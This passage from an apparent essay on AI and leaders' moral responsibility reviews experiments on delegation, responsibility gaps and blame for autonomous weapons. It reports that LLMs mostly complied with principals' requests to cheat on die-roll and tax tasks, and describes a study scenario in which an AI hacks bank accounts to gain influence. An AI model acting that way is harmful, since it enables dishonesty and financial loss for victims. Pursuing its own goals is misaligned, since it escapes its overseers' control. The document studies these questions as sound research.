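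GPT-4 mostly gave honest reports with any of the six combinations. The three newer models mostly kept cheating with five of them, and stopped only when the principal's request ended with the flat prohibition. Models were less likely to cheat on tax from the outset, and in that task the milder messages at the end of the request also worked on every model except Llama. The prohibition at the end of the request was again the most effective.

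Somebody who wants a machine to cheat is unlikely to end the request by forbidding cheating, so someone else has to add the prohibition. They must also foresee the specific wrong, because the general reminder was much less effective. Köbis and colleagues consider such case-by-case prohibitions hard to apply on a large scale. In a government, if the prime minister's own ministry writes the limits into its software, the person they are meant to restrain may have the power to remove them.

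The models date from 2023 and 2024, so these compliance rates don't show how later systems will behave. Newer models don't necessarily refuse more readily, since GPT-4 was the oldest model in this experiment and the easiest to restrain. The researchers could not explain why, but suggested that developers may have trained the newer models more strongly to please users.

### Whether people feel less responsible

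People may have been less honest under vague instructions because they felt less responsible, but the experiments don't directly show how they felt. Zoe Rahwan, one of the lead researchers, said in the Max Planck Institute's summary that using AI "creates a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". When Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and responsible they felt, among many other questions, they found no clear pattern in the answers. Participants might also have chosen "maximize profit" because they thought the dial invited them to seek profit.

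Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, focused on the question about feelings. They recruited 399 people in Jena, Germany, most of them students, for another version of the dictator game. The decider could choose an equal split, which gave each person €10, or an unequal one, which gave the decider €12 and the recipient €2. Some deciders chose alone. Others shared the decision with another person, and the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer replaced the second decider, and a passive player received that decider's money. Participants knew that the computer chose the unequal split as often as a randomly selected human decider had in an earlier session.

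Kirchkamp and Strobel expected people to feel more responsible when deciding with a computer than with another person, because a computer has no free will and can't suffer blame, so it can't take a real share of the responsibility. After choosing, but before learning the result, deciders rated their responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 100. Those who decided with another person rated themselves about 14 points lower than those who decided alone. Those who decided with a computer rated themselves about 2 points lower still, a difference well within the range of chance. Guilt did not differ significantly between any of the groups. People chose selfishly least often when deciding alone, more often with a computer, and most often with another person, but these differences weren't significant either.

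When the responsibility ratings are combined, people who decided with a computer felt about 16 points less responsible than people who decided alone, which suggests that a machine can diffuse responsibility. This gives some support to Erskine's worry that leaders will treat a machine as sharing a duty it can't bear, since participants felt less responsible even though their partner was a program copying someone else's choices. But a human partner had about the same effect, and the argument about leaders requires the machine to have a larger one. Within the margin of error, a machine could lower felt responsibility by up to 9 points more than a person does, or by up to 4 points less.

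People deciding with a computer felt more responsible in one respect, rating their responsibility for the other decider's earnings almost 19 points higher than people with a human partner did. The simplest explanation is that when the computer decided, the player in the other decider's role was passive and had no say, whereas a human partner had also made a choice.

The null result deserves some caution because the finding changed between versions of the paper. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017), in a conference paper also called *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, reported a strong effect on perceived responsibility. The 2018 paper reported no effect of the partner's type on responsibility or guilt, and the journal version, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), kept both the title and that conclusion. All three found that the type of partner had little effect on what people chose.

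The computer in Jena was also far more transparent than any system that would advise a government. Participants knew how it chose, and Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left out the unpredictability of complex software. Erskine expects the illusion of shared responsibility to arise partly because AI systems are opaque, so by her argument a machine that people did not understand should have a bigger effect. The experiment did not test that prediction.

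### How many options a person needs

An experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), *Don't blame me*, comes closer to the position of a leader who receives recommendations. It asked 274 people to oversee an autonomous delivery drone in a simulation. Each person watched ten videos of about 40 seconds in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. Ten seconds after an alarm, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

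A simulated AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, it left six, four, two or one available. The correct action was always available in the first nine situations. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would have a failure to judge. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they had been responsible for the crash.

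People with only one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly.

Participants who appeared to have a choice between several options felt more responsible for the last crash than those who had only one, although nobody could have prevented it. Someone designing a system for a leader could use this effect to lower or raise her sense of responsibility. A single recommendation might make her feel less responsible, while adding an option that no sensible person would choose might make her feel responsible for a decision that the software had in effect already made. Faas and colleagues warn designers against such "pseudo-choices".

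Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions, probably because rejection did nothing to solve the drone's problem. The prime minister also had one proposal, but she had a real alternative, which was to refuse it and let the convoy pass. She might therefore have felt more responsible than the participants who had one option. If her staff had told her she had to act, her position would have been closer to that of those participants.

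No group in the experiment received its options from a human adviser, so a restrictive general might have had the same effect as a restrictive program. The findings on how much responsibility participants assigned to the developer and the AI system are also less clear than those on their own responsibility. Faas and colleagues report that judgements of the developer did not differ between the groups. In their summary, they also report no change in judgements of the AI system, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six options.

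### What carries over to a head of government

The effect of vague instructions is the easiest to imagine in a leader's office. Heads of government usually set aims and leave the methods to others, so they resemble the participants who used the dial more than those who wrote rules. A prime minister who tells a system to give priority to stopping missile deliveries has not specified how many civilians it may put at risk, and she can later think of the farm workers' deaths as the machine's interpretation of a reasonable goal. The finding of greater compliance also applies to leaders, because compliance depends on the delegate and hardly at all on who gives the order.

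The comparison with acting in person applies poorly to leaders. In both the die-roll and the tax studies, 74 per cent of principals said that they would rather do such a task themselves in future, and Köbis and colleagues recommend that people should always have that option. A prime minister cannot attack a convoy herself, so her alternative to a machine is another person, and the differences between what principals asked of machines and of people were small or absent.

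The stakes in the games were also very small. Participants who cheated completely gained 25 cents, and the drone was simulated. Larger stakes could change the result in either direction. A leader who may kill nineteen people has far more reason to examine her conscience than someone who reports a one as a six, but she also has more guilt to escape, and so a stronger motive to believe that the machine decided. The temptation also differs, because everyone in the die-roll task knew that a false report was wrong, whereas a leader may sincerely think that a strike is her duty.

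The players were anonymous, and nobody could vote them out or put them on trial. This removes most of the penalty from blame, *B*, so the experiments come close to testing felt responsibility alone. That is useful for the first premise of the argument, but a leader knows that her name will be on the order. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Fear of exposure might restrain a prime minister who would have cheated as an anonymous player.

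Most participants also decided alone. A head of government has ministers, generals and lawyers around her, who may notice what a vague instruction leaves out. They may also make her feel less responsible before she uses any software. Kirchkamp and Strobel cite an earlier experiment in which 26 per cent of people deciding alone chose the selfish option, compared with 65 per cent when two people had to agree on it. If sharing decisions with her cabinet has already removed most of her sense of responsibility, delegating to a machine may reduce it little further.

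The games also didn't include a rival, and neither the recipient of €2 nor the Red Cross could retaliate. Unlike the prime minister, who also has to fear losing a war, players were held back only by conscience and reputation, so even a small fall in felt responsibility could change what they did.

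## Shared responsibility and responsibility gaps

In Kirchkamp and Strobel's experiment, people felt less responsible when they shared a decision, whether their partner was a person or a computer. The classic study of this effect, John Darley and Bibb Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), was about responsibility shared among people. Students in New York sat in separate rooms and talked about college life over an intercom. One of the voices was a recording of a man who seemed to be having an epileptic seizure. Of the students who believed nobody else could hear him, 85 per cent went for help before his voice cut out, compared with 62 per cent of those who believed one other student was listening and 31 per cent of those who believed four others were.

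Darley and Latané suggested that a lone witness bears all the blame for doing nothing, while a witness in a group shares the blame and may assume someone else has already acted. The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem callous. Many had trembling hands when the experimenter came in, and some asked whether the man was all right.

The presence of other listeners made it easier for each of those students to stay put, but it excused none of them, because each could still have gone for help. The finding applies most directly to the people around a leader. An analyst who doubts the recommendation to strike the convoy may keep quiet because an officer, a lawyer and software will also check it. The prime minister isn't a bystander, because the aircraft stay on the ground until she approves, but she may take her staff's silence as a sign that somebody has checked the recommendation.

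Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, described a related difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard even in principle to identify who is morally responsible for the result. One solution is to hold the person at the top fully responsible, but that person may have known nothing about the matter. Another is to hold the whole organisation responsible, but that treats those who objected like those who went along. Thompson preferred to ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether that official acted out of ignorance or under compulsion.

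Answering Thompson's questions could show that several people were responsible for the farm workers' deaths, perhaps to different degrees. An analyst who knew that the software had learned only from city traffic but did not mention it would be one of them. Such people exist even if finding them takes a long inquiry. In a responsibility gap, an investigator could know everything that everyone did and still find nobody it would be fair to hold responsible.

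### Defining diffusion and gaps

Jiang and Naumov (2025) define both ideas precisely in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. They consider a group of agents, human or artificial, who each make one choice in a fixed order, knowing what earlier agents chose. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome that occurred if the agent could have chosen something that would have prevented it whatever later agents did.

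In symbols, let *γ* stand for the statement that the bad outcome does not happen, and let *v*₁ to *v*ₙ stand for the choices of the *n* agents. Once the earlier agents have chosen, agent *i* can guarantee a good outcome if

∃*v*ᵢ ∀*v*ᵢ₊₁ … ∀*v*ₙ *γ*

This means that agent *i* has at least one choice for which *γ* is true whatever choices are made later. Agent *i* is responsible if this formula is true and *γ* turns out to be false.

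A decision rule allows diffusion if some combination of choices leads to a bad outcome for which two or more agents are responsible. It allows a gap if some combination leads to a bad outcome for which no agent is responsible. Under a rule that allows neither, exactly one agent is responsible for each bad outcome.

Jiang and Naumov use "diffusion" differently from psychologists. They mean only that several agents could each have prevented the outcome, whether or not any of them feels less responsible. They do mention the bystander effect and the "circle of blame" as reasons to avoid diffusion.

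### A leader, a planner and an officer

Suppose an AI planner, the prime minister and an officer vote, in that order, on whether to strike the convoy. In this example, the bad outcome is the strike itself.

If the rule requires all three to approve a strike and they all do, each of them could have prevented it. The planner could have refused first, the prime minister could have refused after the planner approved, and the officer could have refused after both of them. All three are therefore responsible for any strike, so the rule allows responsibility to be diffused but never leaves a gap.

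If any two of the three approvals are enough and all three approve, none of the participants alone could have guaranteed that the strike would not happen. If the planner had refused, the prime minister and the officer could still have approved the strike. If the prime minister had refused after the planner approved, the officer could have supplied the second approval. By the time the officer voted, the strike already had the two approvals it needed.

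| Planner | Prime minister | Officer | Who could have guaranteed that there was no strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | Approves | Nobody |
| Approves | Approves | Refuses | Nobody |
| Approves | Refuses | Approves | The officer |
| Refuses | Approves | Approves | The prime minister and the officer |

The rule allows gaps in the top two rows and diffusion in the bottom row. The prime minister is responsible for approving the strike against the machine's advice but not for approving it with the machine's support. A machine that approved almost everything would make this worse. Either the prime minister or the officer could then in effect launch a strike alone, and whenever the prime minister approved one, neither of them could have guaranteed that it would not happen.

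It seems wrong that three parties can willingly approve a strike and none of them be responsible for it. The problem is the principle behind the definition, that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Jiang and Naumov take this principle from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who stated it in 1969 to argue against it. He held that someone who does wrong for reasons of their own is responsible even if something would have forced them to do it anyway. By that standard, the prime minister can't excuse herself by saying that the officer would have approved the strike without her.

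Jiang and Naumov also mention another definition, under which a person is responsible if their action made the outcome certain. Under the rule requiring two approvals, the planner's vote left the outcome open, and the prime minister's approval then made it certain. The prime minister alone is therefore responsible under this definition, though she is not responsible under the one based on prevention. A leader who wants an excuse could choose the definition that suits her.

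The planner's responsibility is only formal. Jiang and Naumov count artificial agents the same way as other agents, but suggest that, for now, moral and legal responsibility for what they do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. Under the rule requiring all three approvals, responsibility for the planner's third of the votes would therefore pass to people, possibly including the government that bought it.

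### Changing the order

Changing the order in which people choose can sometimes close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. Each dancer picks a red, white or blue costume, and the team is disqualified unless a man and a woman wear the same colour. If they choose at the same time and all pick different colours, nobody is responsible because nobody could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible for the disqualification. If she chooses last, she can always match one of them, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't.

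A government could use the same device by having the prime minister decide last, with the power to veto any strike. She would then be responsible for every strike, although others might share the responsibility.

Having people decide in turn does not prevent a responsibility gap under every rule. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If neither does and the prisoner is innocent, neither could have saved him alone, whichever of them chose first. The same gap would arise with an automated defence system that fired unless the prime minister and an officer both cancelled the launch. If neither did, each could truthfully say that cancelling alone would not have been enough.

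A person can easily check a rule for three voters by hand, but 30 people who each say yes or no can produce more than a billion combinations. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking a rule written as a compact formula is hard in general. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, which is thought to be harder. Checking that a rule has neither is only Π₂-complete. These results describe the hardest cases, and most chains of command are probably simpler. But a government with many layers of delegated authority, some of them in software, could easily have a gap that nobody has noticed.

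### Who answers for the rule

Someone decided that two of the three approvals would be enough. If it was the prime minister, she could have required all three and then refused the strike. Counting her choice of rule, she had a way to prevent the deaths, so there is no responsibility gap. This goes slightly beyond Jiang and Naumov's definitions, which allow each agent only one choice.

The result is less satisfying if her predecessor chose the rule. Even if he had required all three approvals, the three could later have approved the strike. He could not have guaranteed a good outcome without forbidding such strikes altogether, so under the definition he bears no responsibility. Yet he may have been careless in adopting a rule that would leave nobody responsible for a disaster. That would be a failure in the duties of his office, but the definition leaves it out because it covers only who could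 have prevented the strike.

The prime minister could also have changed the rule after she took office. A leader who inherits a bad arrangement and keeps it because it is convenient has made a choice of her own.

### The responsibility-gap argument

Philosophers writing about AI usually mean a different kind of gap, one that arises because nobody controls what a machine does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias made this argument about machines that learn.

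1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if the person has enough control over it, which requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Machines that learn develop their own rules from experience and may change them while in use.
3. Their manufacturers and operators therefore cannot, even in principle, fully predict or control what they will do.
4. So for some of what these machines do, there is nobody whom it would be fair to hold responsible.

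Matthias thought that society would have to give up such machines or accept the gap. His first premise is weak because a person may be unable to predict a particular mistake and still know that some will happen. Nobody can predict which day a badly maintained lorry's brakes will fail, but we still blame the owner who keeps sending it out. Matthias's argument therefore works best for people who had no reason to expect trouble.

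Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He added a premise from the just war tradition, that it is wrong to fight with a weapon unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender, and considered who might be responsible.

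Sparrow ruled out the programmers, who may have warned the military about the aircraft's limits and could not control the choices it made after leaving them. He compared holding them responsible to blaming parents for what their grown children do. He ruled out the commander because the order to launch did not determine what the aircraft attacked, and the more autonomous the aircraft, the less fair it is to blame the commander. He ruled out the aircraft itself because nobody can punish something that can't suffer. Since this left nobody to hold responsible, he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

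Sparrow's argument depends on a machine being independent enough to relieve its commander of responsibility but not independent enough to bear responsibility itself. He compared such machines to child soldiers, who act for themselves but are not fully responsible for what they do. But the comparison also weakens his argument, because most people would blame the adults who armed the children and sent them to fight.

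Sparrow's conclusion is also narrower than it may look, because he accepted that the autonomous weapons of his day were like other long-range weapons. The aircraft in the border dispute searched for vehicles of a type people had approved, so by his reasoning they might be closer to a cruise missile than to the aircraft in his example.

### The commander's answer

Military lawyers often reply that there is no gap, because commanders are always accountable for the weapons and tactics their forces use. A commander's superiors can dismiss, discipline or prosecute them whether the weapon is a rifle or an autonomous aircraft. Wood (2024) gives a philosophical version of this argument in a short reply to Isaac Taylor, who had written about collective responsibility and AI. Wood argues that, despite the hype about autonomy, one or more people will almost always be obviously responsible for the decision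 to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows.

This guarantees that someone will answer for the harm, but Sparrow objected that it might be unfair to hold that person responsible. A state could also ensure that someone answers by choosing an officer at random, which would be unfair. The reply is stronger when the commander accepted the post knowing its terms, as naval captains do.

An ethics teacher at the US Naval Academy raises the problem of fairness in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022). In one example, a commander's drone is clearing a room and classifies a person inside as a combatant in a split second, using radar and laser sensors that the commander can't easily interpret. It kills the person before anyone can intervene. It would be unreasonable to put the whole burden of responsibility on the commander, even if someone could later explain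 what the algorithm did.

The proposed solution is for institutions to assign responsibility as they assign taxes and benefits. They can impose criminal or civil liability, damage to a career or public disapproval, and need not impose all of these on the same person. A company might compensate the victims of a badly designed weapon while the commander loses a promotion. To decide what is fair, people should imagine choosing the arrangement without knowing which position they will occupy, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. Someone who might become either a young lieutenant or a senior politician would not agree to a scheme that ruined the lieutenant and protected the politician. A scheme chosen this way would extend accountability to the civilian leaders who decide where to go to war and why.

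The teacher has seen computer simulations that defence consultants use to study tactics and that influence what equipment officers will have. The simulations included no civilians. A lieutenant who later has to choose between bad options in a crowded street did not create that problem alone.

Institutions that assign responsibility in this way can make sure that someone answers for a harm, but this only partly addresses the gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, because they asked who deserves blame. A fair scheme of sanctions might penalise people who do not deserve blame, much as a company may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault.

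### Gaps as a choice

Filler argues that AI does not inherently create accountability gaps, and he attributes any that exist to "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". He reasons from the law of war, which requires commanders to be able to reasonably foresee the effects of their weapons. If people can't reliably understand how a system will behave in a particular setting, using it there is neither ethical nor legal. When such a system kills the wrong people, the commanders who authorised it are culpable because they used it anyway.

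Filler argues that commanders who cannot explain when, why and under what conditions one of these systems is reliable should not delegate lethal action to it. Armed forces should deploy it only when they can show who will be accountable. Developers would answer for design limits they could foresee, operators for their judgement in context, commanders for authorising the use, and states for the laws and institutions around it. He thinks dividing responsibility this way does not dilute it, because each party has the authority to act on its share. He also fears that senior leaders will plead ignorance and let their subordinates take the blame, a practice he calls moral car washing.

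Filler's argument resolves many supposed gaps. If the software that recommended the strike on the convoy had been trained only on data from cities, somebody could have found this out and forbidden its use in the countryside, so the strike would be an ordinary case of negligence. The argument is less conclusive for systems that are properly tested and well understood. If such a system misidentifies one vehicle in a thousand, it will eventually kill someone even though nobody was negligent.

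Filler could reply that whoever accepted the one-in-a-thousand risk is still responsible for the death. Following the political philosopher Michael Walzer, he holds that leaders who cause harm for good reasons still carry a "moral remainder", a burden that justification does not remove. On this view, a leader can be responsible for deaths without being to blame for them. Filler also thinks that refusing to use AI can be wrong if it would have protected civilians better than a human process, so a leader can't avoid moral responsibility just by not using it.

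If responsibility gaps result from choices, governments can also choose to have them. Filler writes about what commanders and institutions ought to do, but a head of government who does not want to answer for a strike has a reason to leave it unclear who is accountable.

### Whether human warfare leaves the same gap

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accepts that autonomous weapons will cause some harms for which no court can convict anyone. But he objects that critics should compare the weapons with human soldiers rather than with perfect accountability. In his view, a responsibility gap is a reason to prohibit autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the one soldiers leave.

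He starts with direct criminal responsibility. A person who uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime on purpose is as guilty as one who uses a rifle, and so is someone who activates it knowing that a war crime is virtually certain. Having many people involved may even help a prosecutor. If a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen, the officer who activated it may not have known that it could not tell them apart, but the programmer who tested it may have known. A court could then convict the programmer of aiding and abetting the crime.

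Heller concedes that there is a real gap when a weapon makes a mistake that nobody could have expected. But the law has the same gap for people. A bombardier commits no war crime if an unexpected wind carries the bomb into a village, and neither does a soldier who attacks an ambulance in the honest belief that it is an enemy tank. Even a grossly negligent belief can be a defence, because the law requires intent, knowledge or, in some cases, recklessness. A commander's liability for failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime does not fill the gap in either case, since there has been no crime. Scharf and Bazzy consider adapting this doctrine, along with liability for assisting a crime, to fit AI in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (2026).

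For Heller, the question is therefore whether autonomous weapons will make unpunishable mistakes more often than soldiers do. Suppose that human pilots wrongly attack civilians in 40 of every 1,000 strikes, and that 36 of these attacks are honest mistakes for which no court could convict anyone. Suppose also that autonomous aircraft wrongly attack civilians in 20 of every 1,000 strikes, and that no court could convict anyone for any of them. By Heller's measure, the aircraft leave a smaller gap, with 20 unpunishable attacks instead of 36. But the share of wrongful attacks that are unpunishable rises from 90 to 100 per cent.

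Victims have good reason to care about the total number of attacks. A leader considering her own position would also care about the share, because it affects what she can expect if something goes wrong. In the formula for her personal deterrent, the aircraft lower both *p*, the chance of a bad result, and *B*, the harm she would suffer from being blamed. The fall in *p* is not a concern if the aircraft really are safer. Critics of acting through AI worry about the fall in *B*, which a lower total number of mistakes does not cancel.

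Marta Bo (2025), a senior researcher at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law, answers Heller in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She agrees that human warfare already leaves a gap, but denies that it has to. She attributes the gap to the law's focus on intended harm, governments' lack of will to pursue other harm, and many people's belief that some mistakes are inevitable. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility disappears in an ordinary air strike. The person who estimates casualties may feel that the commander pressed for an unrealistic figure, while the commander may believe that the estimate was sound. Both can then blame poor intelligence. If people accept this as the standard, a new weapon can be judged acceptable for being no worse than a system that already fails to hold people responsible.

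Bo's other reason is that nobody can cleanly compare human errors with machine errors. Most armed forces plan to combine people with AI in teams. People choose and label the data and decide what counts as suspicious behaviour, and the system then shapes what people see and approve. When such a team kills the wrong person, investigators may be unable to separate the human mistake from the machine's. Comparable statistics on human targeting errors may not exist either. Bo therefore thinks the problem goes beyond many hands. It is hard to find who was responsible, and software has also changed the judgement of the people involved.

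*The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) defends comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers. Heller argues that objections about poor data and unrealistic testing also apply to soldiers, since no army can train people for every situation or expose them to a realistic fear of death. There are also statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot, and psychologists have studied how people decide under pressure. He would put the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, and would support a ban if machines never complied with the law better than soldiers.

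Heller and Bo are partly answering different questions. Heller asks whether accountability gives a reason to prohibit a weapon, so he has to compare the weapon with what people would use in its place. Bo asks what the law should do about harm that nobody intended, and the failings of human armies are no reason to leave the law as it is. Her proposals would make it easier to convict people who failed to supervise a system or knowingly took a risk, which would reduce the responsibility gap in both human and autonomous warfare.

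Showing that AI makes leaders more reckless requires a comparison with purely human processes, like Heller's, because leaders who rely on pilots can already plead honest mistake. But Bo explains that this comparison is difficult because, when a prime minister acts through officers who rely on software, there may be no purely human process to compare.

### Whether the argument reaches the leader

Matthias and Sparrow asked who is responsible for a particular act by a machine. A leader's decision comes earlier, when she sends the machine into a dispute with a rival, and she controls that decision even though she may not control which truck the machine attacks. If she knew that it was unpredictable, she chose the risk, and its unpredictability counts against her. Heller makes a similar point about operators, who could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon that had already behaved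 unpredictably.

The prime minister's responsibility depends largely on what she knew. If her staff told her that the system had learned only in cities, she took a risk she understood. If they didn't tell her but she could have asked, her ignorance is a poor excuse, at least by Filler's standard. If nobody knew, and careful testing would not have revealed the problem, her case comes closest to a responsibility gap. Even then, she probably knew that such systems make mistakes and that a mistake on a tense border could start a war.

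A defender of Sparrow could reply that this makes her responsible for taking a gamble, but not for nineteen deaths. Another leader might take the same gamble and kill nobody, and it seems odd to blame one far more than the other. Philosophers disagree about whether luck should affect blame in this way. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard have proposed that people who deploy such weapons should accept responsibility for the results in advance, as a "moral gambit". Even if philosophers never settle this disagreement, a leader who expects to answer for the gamble has a reason not to take it lightly.

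The case against the leader is weaker when she doesn't know she is gambling. If a decision-support system has given her false confidence, what was unpredictable was the advice she used to judge the risk. She still chose to rely on software she did not understand, but a patient who follows a doctor's computer-assisted diagnosis does the same, and few people would call the patient reckless.

The law is also less likely than morality to hold the leader responsible. Apart from the rules on command responsibility, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so knowingly taking a risk may not be enough for a conviction. A strike on a neighbour's soldiers could also start a war without killing civilians or breaking the rules on how to fight. Most of the debate about responsibility gaps concerns war crimes, and little of it covers a leader whose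 weapons hit exactly what she wanted them to hit. Heller thinks the accountability objection is overstated, but takes more seriously the worry that autonomous weapons will make it easier for states to go to war.

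## Who gets blamed when a machine carried out the act

A court may never try a prime minister for a strike like the one on the convoy, but voters, her own party and the neighbouring state can still blame her. The second premise of the argument about leaders is that she can expect less blame if she acts through AI. To test this, we need to find out whom people blame, fairly or not, and whether they blame someone less for acting through a machine than through human subordinates.

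Critics of military AI disagree about who would be blamed, and some expect it to be the machine. Filler writes that an algorithm can become a "synthetic scapegoat". He mainly means that leaders will use it to excuse their actions to themselves, but a public that sees machines as agents might accept the same excuse.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish predicted in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame would fall on the person nearest the machine. She compared that person to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that a human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the institutions behind it. Her cases included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In the border dispute, the person nearest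 the machine would be the officer who launched the aircraft.

Subordinates would also take the blame in Filler's moral car washing, but senior leaders would shift it onto them by claiming ignorance, a lack of control over the system and a lack of access to the evidence.

Using a machine could instead increase the blame on the human who chose it. An autonomous weapon is an unusual choice, and people may ask the prime minister why she made it.

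More than one of these predictions could come true after the same strike. The public might think the aircraft malfunctioned, want the officer dismissed and vote the prime minister out. A study that finds more blame for a machine therefore doesn't show that anyone else escaped blame.

### What a human intermediary already does

In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating a decision to someone else. In their laboratory game, one player could choose a fair or unfair division of money, or let a second player choose. The recipients could then punish the other players, and the researchers used these punishments to measure whom they held responsible. When the second player chose the unfair division, recipients mostly punished that player and largely spared the one who had delegated. Avoiding punishment was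 also a strong motive for delegating.

Hamman and colleagues showed that people can get selfish results through an agent they hire, and Bartling and Fischbacher's game suggests that the victims may not punish them for it. The game involved no machines, so a leader who acts through generals and pilots may already have this protection.

Suppose a prime minister would receive 6 units of blame for carrying out an attack herself and 4 for ordering a general to do it. If she would receive 3 for acting through AI, the technology reduces her blame by only 1 compared with using the general. If she would receive 5, acting through AI brings her less blame than attacking in person but more than using the general. A study that compares AI only with acting in person would show a reduction in blame in both cases.

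In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl reported a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. They concluded that artificial agents could give people a stronger incentive to delegate sensitive decisions.

This directly supports the second premise, although the setting is far from politics. A player in a laboratory game has no duty to explain herself to the people she harms, whereas a parliament can ask a prime minister why she used a machine, what she knew about it and who advised her, and may punish her for the answers as much as for the deaths. Still, the experiment shows that people sometimes punish a person less because the delegate was a machine, even though a human delegate would have been easier to punish.

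### Blame for the operator

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. The experiments varied how much autonomy the human and the machine had, and measured support for using force, trust, and blame for the drone operator when a mistake killed civilians.

People blamed the operator less as the machine became more autonomous. Interpersonal trust also declined, but trust in the system's reliability barely changed. It is therefore unlikely that people blamed the operator less because they thought the more autonomous machines were better or worse at their job. They more likely thought that an operator who had done less deserved less blame.

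The nearest human received less blame as the machine took over, but this is consistent with Elish's claim that operators take more blame than their limited control justifies, because blame can fall and still be excessive. If automation cut an operator's control over a strike from 90 per cent to 10 per cent, while the public's blame for him fell from 90 to 40 on a scale of 100, he would get less blame than before but four times as much as his share of control would suggest. To test for a crumple zone, researchers would have to compare the fall in blame with the fall in control.

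McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, also found that people who hand over a task get less of the blame. Participants blamed soldiers who did harm themselves more than soldiers who had outsourced their duties to robots that did identical harm, and they blamed the drivers of ordinary cars more than the users of autonomous ones. Blame moved towards others as the soldiers and drivers became less involved, or if they did not know about the programming that led to the harm.

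These results may not protect the prime minister. Blame that an infantryman sheds could pass to the people above him, and she is at the top of that chain. If the public sees the operator's part as small, it may pay more attention to whoever decided to make it small. Leaders would then be blamed more as operators were blamed less, which is the reverse of moral car washing.

### Blame for the machine

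How much people blame a machine depends partly on its label. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024), a University of Essex press release, describes research by Rael Dawtry and colleagues. People saw fairly simple machines, such as those in factories, as more able to act for themselves and more blameworthy when the researchers called them "autonomous robots" rather than "machines". Dawtry expects people to blame robots more as robots become, or are made to seem, more sophisticated.

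After the strike on the convoy, the defence ministry could truthfully say either that an autonomous system had misidentified the trucks or that the air force had fired on them. Bellaby argues in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?* that complex machine learning gives the impression that weapons make their own decisions, which creates an illusion that their human operators are protected from responsibility. If the public shares this illusion, the ministry has a reason to encourage it.

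In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied how blame changes with what the human asked for. Participants from Britain and the United States read about a person who used an AI system that hacked bank accounts and caused financial losses. They rated the human's and the AI's blame separately, each from 0 to 100.

About 160 people each read one of three versions of a scenario. In the first, a person told an AI to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the person told it only to make money, and the AI decided to hack. In the third, the AI decided that money would help it gain the influence it wanted, and it hacked the accounts without being told to make money or to hack.

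| Who chose the goal and the method | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The human chose both | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The human chose the goal, the AI the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

In Carro and Lagnado's scenario, observers gave 37 points less blame to the person who gave the AI only a goal than to the person who asked for the crime. Blame did not fall further when the AI invented its own goal, so the reduction came from leaving the method open. Köbis and colleagues had found that people cheat far more when they can give a machine a vague goal. The lower blame would give a calculating leader a second reason to be vague.

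The scores also show that people don't divide a fixed amount of blame. When the human chose both the goal and the method, the two ratings added up to 134. Both were high because participants could blame the human for giving a criminal order and the AI for carrying it out.

The prime minister's approval of the strike falls somewhere between the first two versions. She chose violence and approved the type of target, but the aircraft decided which vehicles fitted the description. If she had told an AI planner only to stop the missile deliveries, and the planner had launched the aircraft on its own, her case would be closer to the second version. Even then, the comparison would understate her blame, because anyone who tells a military system to stop a missile convoy can expect it to use force, while nobody expects a request to make money to end in hacked accounts.

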